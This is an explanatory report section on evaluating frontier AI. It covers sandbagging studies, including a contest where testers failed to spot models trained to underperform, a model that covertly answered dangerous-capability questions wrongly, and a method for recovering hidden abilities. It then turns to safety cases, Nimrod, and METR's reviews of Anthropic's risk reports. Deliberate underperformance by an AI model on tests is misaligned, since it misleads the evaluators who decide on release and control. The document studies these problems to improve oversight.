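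These results bear on the safety buffer, a precaution that Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework both discussed. Testers look for easier abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones, so that the company has some warning. Barnett and Thiergart object that the two kinds of ability might appear together, or so close together that the dangerous one arrives before the next round of tests. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally reach higher scores at large budgets. A fixed budget can therefore understate their abilities by more than it did for older models, and a buffer that used to be wide enough may be too narrow for them.

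McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to report a curve of scores against computing budget instead of a single number. If the curve is still rising at the budget limit, readers know that the score is not a maximum. A flat curve shows only that more effort of the same kind does not help. For example, Glazunov and Brand expected scores with Meta's buffer overflow prompt to level off at about 50% however many attempts a model had, yet GPT-4 Turbo got 100% with better tools.

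### Models that underperform on purpose

The usual remedies for weak elicitation assume that the model is not working against the tester. A model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms on a test, would violate that assumption. The AI Security Institute has found that models can sometimes sandbag when prompted to, but it had no evidence that they do so spontaneously, according to a summary by the law firm CMS, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026).

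In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) staged a contest to find out whether testers would notice models deliberately underperforming. One group prepared five models. They trained two to score below their real ability on certain tests, and could switch the full ability back on, which proved that the models still had it. The other three were not sandbagging, although the group had given two of them odd habits to mislead the testers. A second group had to work out which models were sandbagging.

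In the first phase, the testers had 160 person-hours. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity for signs of deception, but they could not train the models. They classified only one of the five models correctly, which is worse than random guessing would be expected to do. They flagged all three ordinary models as sandbaggers and cleared one of the two real sandbaggers, confidently naming it the only model fit to deploy. Their measurements of internal activity had suggested that this model was sandbagging, but they did not trust the method enough to act on it.

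In the second phase, the testers had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Their most useful technique was to train a model on one correct answer to a test question and see how far its score on the whole test rose. This exposed the sandbagger they had cleared in the first phase and led them to stop suspecting one of the three ordinary models. They still wrongly flagged the other two, and they now missed the sandbagger they had caught earlier, so they judged two of the five models correctly.

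Lack of time explains some of these errors. The testers never trained one of the two ordinary models they wrongly flagged. They also didn't train the missed sandbagger on an example from hacking challenges, the only tests on which it underperformed. When the researchers tried this after the contest, its score rose by about 35 points. But more time would not have prevented every false alarm, because training also improved some ordinary models. One gained ten points on a set of difficult science questions.

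Five models and one team of testers are too few to estimate an error rate. The contest was also hard by design, since the first group was trying to fool the second, so it is a better guide to what a dishonest developer could get past an auditor than to sandbagging that arises by accident. In an easier practice round, the testers had caught one of two sandbagging models and raised no false alarms.

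In October 2026, *Propensities Please* (Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues) measured how strongly a label on a test could affect a model that had a reason to sandbag. The researchers gave ordinary data-analysis questions to Kimi K2.6, a model with published weights, asking each question once on its own and once with a note presenting it as part of a dangerous-capability test. With the note, the model deliberately gave wrong answers to 43% of the questions it had previously got right, compared with none without the note.

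The researchers had instructed Kimi K2.6 to underperform covertly on dangerous-capability tests, so the 43% shows that the model could follow such an instruction selectively. It does not measure how often the model sandbags in normal use. In most cases where the model answered correctly despite the note, its written reasoning had questioned whether the note was true. After the researchers trained it on invented documents that made the note more believable, the figure rose to 96%.

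Haroen and colleagues had first looked for models that, without being told to, behaved well only because they suspected oversight. None of the 13 they examined reliably did. Real tests do not usually carry a label like theirs, but a model may recognise a test without one. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier work in which leading models behaved differently when being evaluated.

### Recovering hidden abilities

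Testers can find out what a sandbagger can do without detecting that it is sandbagging. In the contest run by Taylor and colleagues, training on a single correct example restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, including the one the researchers trained afterwards. A tester could train every model this way and use the higher score, whatever caused the rise. False alarms would then matter much less. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training to developers as a short-term measure.

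The higher score can also mislead. After training on one example of a winning game, most of the models played tic-tac-toe almost perfectly. But their computer opponent always responded in the same way, so they could repeat that game to win.

*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, August 2026) presents a method that recovers hidden ability without changing a model's weights. The researchers record the model's internal activity both when it answers honestly and when it underperforms. At a given layer, this activity is a list of numbers, h. The average difference between the two conditions gives a direction, v, scaled to length one. The researchers then replace the activity's value along v with t, its value when the model is honest, so that h becomes h − (h·v)v + tv.

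They tried this on eleven models trained to underperform on multiple-choice questions and recovered 94 to 101% of the gap between the sandbagged and honest scores. (A figure above 100% means the altered model did slightly better than the honest one.) Two to five pairs of honest and underperforming examples were enough to find the direction. Further training worked about as well.

Both approaches need more access than an ordinary user has. Further training requires correct examples of the right kind and either access to the weights or a developer willing to run the training. In Taylor and colleagues' contest, training on examples from other tasks barely improved the model that underperformed only on hacking challenges. Correct examples are easy to find for known hacking techniques, but Barnett and Thiergart point out that none exist for an ability no human has. Taylor and colleagues suggest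 rewarding a model for good results instead of showing it correct answers, but this works only if testers can recognise a good result.

Le and colleagues' method doesn't require correct answers, but it does require access to the model's internal activity and a sample of that activity from when the model is being honest. The researchers knew how to get this sample because they had built most of their models themselves, but a tester with an unfamiliar model might not. Le and colleagues also found that the direction depended on how the model had come to sandbag, so a tester could not simply reuse one from a model that had come to sandbag in a different way. On a model that other researchers had built, the method recovered only 44% of the gap, and it failed on models protected by circuit-breaking, a technique that disrupts a model's internal activity to block harmful output.

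Models trained to sandbag may also be a poor guide to models that start sandbagging on their own. Taylor and colleagues warn that underperformance trained in directly may be easier to remove than underperformance that serves a model's own goals. But a model that had to work out when to sandbag might reveal this in its written reasoning. Researchers need a naturally occurring case to settle the question, and Haroen and colleagues did not find one.

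Haroen and colleagues want developers to let independent evaluators use their method, which involves training the model under test. Outsiders who can't train the model are in roughly the same position as Taylor and colleagues' testers in the first phase. If a developer argues that its model is too weak to cause serious harm, these outsiders have to rely largely on the developer's own elicitation.

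## Safety cases: requiring an argument for safety

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Developers who publish red-team results usually list what their testers tried and found, and leave readers to judge whether the model is safe enough. A developer making a safety case has to argue that it is. Where a regulator requires a safety case, a developer with a weak argument cannot go ahead, even if nobody has shown that its system is dangerous.

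The argument starts from a broad claim, for example that a reactor will not expose people nearby to dangerous radiation. Engineers divide this into narrower claims until they can support each one with evidence, such as a calculation or a test result. They also explain why the evidence supports the claim and state their assumptions, such as that staff will inspect a certain valve every month. A reviewer who disagrees can point to the step that fails.

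*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Britain extended the requirement to offshore oil and gas installations in 1992, four years after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. By 2014, about three quarters of British military aircraft had safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that links claims to evidence.

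An "acceptably safe" system can still carry some risk. British regulators expect companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing them until further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. Feakins and colleagues point out that if risk is probability multiplied by severity, even a tiny chance of human extinction seems to make the risk infinite. They think the British principle eases this problem. But someone still has to judge when the cost of more safety is out of proportion to the benefit, and an AI company that judges this for itself has money at stake.

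### The proposal for AI

In March 2024 Joshua Clymer, Nick Gabrieli, David Krueger and Thomas Larsen proposed in *Safety Cases* that developers of advanced AI make such arguments too. They were concerned with catastrophes on the scale of thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, and they described four kinds of argument:

- Inability: the system is too weak to cause a catastrophe.
- Control: the system might be able to cause one, but measures such as monitoring and restricted access would prevent it.
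- Trustworthiness: the system would behave well even if it could get past those measures.
- Deference: AI advisers that people have good reason to trust judge the system to be safe.

Marie Davidsen Buhl and colleagues followed in October 2024 with *Safety cases for frontier AI*, which deals more with how companies and governments could use safety cases. They want each one to set out its scope, the safety objectives, the arguments and the evidence. A company could use a safety case to make its own release decisions, and a government could require one before release.

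Red teaming can supply evidence for most of these arguments. Capability tests provide evidence about inability, and attacks on a monitoring system provide evidence about control. Trustworthiness is harder to test. Barnett and Thiergart discuss honeypots, which are staged situations where a model seems able to do harm without anyone noticing. A model that tries to do harm in a honeypot shows that it is misaligned, but one that behaves well may have recognised the test.

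### An inability argument about hacking

Arthur Goemans and colleagues worked out an inability argument in more detail in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (November 2024). Their top claim is that a model does not have hacking abilities that pose an unacceptable risk. To support it, a developer identifies risk scenarios, derives test tasks from them, decides how to run the tests, and connects the results to the claim.

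Suppose that in one scenario, criminals with little technical skill use the model to break into a hospital's network and lock its files for ransom. They would have to find a way in, take over more machines and avoid detection. The developer builds a simulated network, gives the model hacking tools and a computing budget, and finds that it never gets beyond the first machine. The argument then depends on four premises.

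| Step | What the developer has to show | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Risk scenarios | The list covers every realistic way the model could add seriously to the risk | Attackers use a route that nobody listed |
| Test tasks | A model that cannot do the tasks could not help much in the scenarios | The real attack is easier than the task, or requires a different skill |
| Elicitation | Attackers could not get more out of the model than the testers did | The testers used poor prompts or tools, stopped too early, or did not notice sandbagging |
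| Results | The model's success rate is below the level that would be dangerous | There were too few trials, or the grading was wrong |

The argument fails at the top level if the developer misses a scenario. Every test on the hospital network could be accurate, and the model might still help someone attack a water company through a supplier's software. The argument also fails at a lower level if weak elicitation understates what the model can do. If a developer had put Meta's low score for GPT-4 Turbo into this template in 2024, the argument would have looked sound until Glazunov and Brand retested the model with better tools.

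Small doubts also add up. If a reviewer is 95% confident in each of the four premises, their confidence that all four are true is about 81% (0.95⁴) if the doubts are independent, and could be as low as 80% if they are not. A false premise would leave the top claim without support, though it would not prove the model dangerous.

Putting red-team results into a safety case requires the developer to state the premises that connect those results to safety, and a reviewer can ask for evidence of each premise. It does not make the results themselves stronger evidence.

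Inability arguments are also getting harder to make. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to find a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. The tasks were not hard enough to provide one. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment partly on trends from earlier models and information from Anthropic.

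Several developers say that their biology evaluations can no longer rule out a "high" risk of misuse, according to the 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus, a research agenda by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues. These developers must instead argue that their safeguards will hold. That is also difficult, since the same document cites a competition that produced over 60,000 successful attacks on the safeguards of 19 AI products.

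### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod disaster

Nancy Leveson, who studies system safety at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, criticised safety cases well before anyone proposed them for advanced AI. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she warned that, because of confirmation bias, people whose job is to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. She thought engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe.

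Red teamers already look for failures, but a safety case could waste the value of that work. If a company commissions ten exercises and bases its argument only on the eight with clean results, it is using red teaming for reassurance and ignoring the failures that the other two found.

The best-known example of a bad safety case comes from the Royal Air Force. In September 2006, a Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the document was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. The people preparing it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the work as paperwork. BAE Systems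 had left about 40% of the hazards open.

Feakins and colleagues take the term "paper safety" from this history, meaning a safety case that merely rubber-stamps a decision. Feffer and colleagues call the same danger in red teaming security theater. One disaster cannot show that safety cases do more harm than good overall, and Haddon-Cave did not want to abolish them. He wanted shorter documents, called "risk cases", that people would actually use.

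Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has applied a similar criticism to AI. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025), he argues that safety cases would have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence about risk. A safety case fails if it concludes that the risk is high, so its writers are under pressure to conclude otherwise, whereas an honest risk report can reach that conclusion. Feakins and colleagues reply that engineers who prepare safety cases properly collect evidence about risk throughout a system's development, and that Greenblatt's criticism fits the AI versions of safety cases better than the original method.

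### Whether AI researchers have borrowed only the name

Feakins and colleagues work at the University of York, a long-standing centre of research on safety cases. They support using safety cases for AI but think AI researchers have left out much of the method.

Feakins and colleagues object mainly to when AI developers would make the safety case. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and update it until the system is retired. In most AI proposals, developers start with a finished model and argue that it is safe to release. Feakins and colleagues argue that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". An AI developer following the older method would record, for example, whether it had removed material about weapons from the training data and whether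 it had considered the risks of a design that hides the model's reasoning.

Feakins and colleagues also find gaps in individual proposals. At one point in their hacking template, Goemans and colleagues give evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, but don't argue why that evidence is enough. This is a serious omission because the assumptions about elicitation and missed scenarios belong in that argument. In another paper, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute imply that arguments about a company's safety culture matter only for weaker systems. Feakins and colleagues think culture may matter more for powerful systems, because outsiders understand them less well.

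Feakins and colleagues add that none of the AI safety case work they cite had been formally peer reviewed, probably because the field moves so fast. Their list, which they call illustrative, includes the safety policies of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which nobody would expect a journal to review. The arguments may still be right, but governments and international reports have relied on this work, and few safety case specialists seem to have checked it first.

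Starting earlier would help with some weaknesses of red teaming. If a developer can show that it filtered dangerous biology out of the training data, it has a reason beyond test results to believe that the model lacks that knowledge. But developers would still need good tests. Feakins and colleagues' sample argument, which covers weapons and deceptive models, takes its evidence from existing AI safety research, so the problems with elicitation remain.

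### Opposing arguments and independent reviewers

Clymer and colleagues anticipated the problem of bias. They proposed that a separate group write a risk case, which argues that the system is dangerous, and that regulators weigh it against the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that the people who invented risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. Neither objection shows that a separate group would fail to find mistakes in an AI company's argument.

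A less adversarial method is to list "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might be false or its evidence misleading, and to investigate each one. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Stephen Barrett and colleagues applied this method to the hacking argument. They found it hard to quantify how confident a reader should be, but the attempt could improve the safety case. In the hospital example, one defeater would be that the testers gave the model too small a computing budget, which the developer could test by raising the budget.

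Buhl and colleagues favour review by independent experts. The Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had endorsed BAE Systems' work without reading the reports. Independent reviewers need time and access to check the argument, and a reason to care whether it is right.

The best reply to critics of safety cases is that developers who don't write them rely on the same assumptions. A company that releases a model after a clean red-team exercise has assumed that its testers covered the important scenarios and drew out the model's abilities. Barnett and Thiergart, who are sceptical of what evaluations can establish, also want developers to state and justify these assumptions.

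### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic has gone further than most companies in publishing such arguments. In October 2025 it released a trial version, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, described as practice for obligations the company might later have under its own policy. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in it that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own and contributing substantially to a catastrophe.

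The section on misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) resembles a safety case. It has eight numbered claims, some divided into narrower ones. Anthropic argues, for example, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that runs through all of their behaviour. Another claim is that the company has considered enough threats, which is the premise about scenarios in the hacking template. In a list of limitations, Anthropic concedes that its models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may recognise tests more often, than it believes.

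In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

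In Clymer and colleagues' terms, METR mostly accepted the inability argument and put much less weight on control and trustworthiness. The reassurance is therefore temporary, because more capable models will weaken the inability argument and Anthropic will then need the arguments METR found less convincing.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight." They based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they checked the company's reasoning but ran no tests of their own. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR made minor changes in response to the company's comments and kept all its conclusions.

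METR has also reviewed Anthropic's arguments about AI that automates AI research. In May, METR (2026) judged that the relevant section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and then reviewed the changes Anthropic planned to make. For the August report, METR had much greater access to the company's data but still found that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again accepts that catastrophic risk was low, but says it is plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

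These reviews are good evidence that outsiders can find weaknesses in a written argument and that a company may revise it in response, but weaker evidence that anyone can settle whether the conclusion is true. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that outsiders are ready to "verify" safety cases, because the field has no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control. Anthropic's numbered claims give reviewers something specific to examine, but it is hard to say what observation would disprove a claim that something is "somewhat unlikely".

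The August report is best described as a partial safety case. It has the claims, evidence, stated limitations and outside review, but Anthropic estimates how large the risk is across a group of models, while a traditional safety case argues that one system meets a standard in a particular use. The report also came out two months after the release of Claude Mythos 5, one of the models it covers, whereas an offshore operator in Britain needs the regulator to accept its safety case before it can start work.

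### What laws and company policies require

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes close to requiring a safety case. Companies can voluntarily sign the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Before putting a model with systemic risk on the market, a signatory has to explain to the EU's AI Office why it considers the risks acceptable, what safety margins it has allowed, and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate its justification. The code also calls for independent outside evaluation, with some exceptions. California's SB 53, also from 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, but it does not require them to argue that the risk is acceptable.

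Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls for a safety case before general release of a model that has reached one of the company's critical capability levels. The company itself decides whether the argument is good enough.

Anthropic's policy now provides for regular risk reports, but people dispute what happens if the company cannot make a convincing argument for safety. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin says the third version of the policy abandoned unilateral commitments to slow down or stop in that situation (recounted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.
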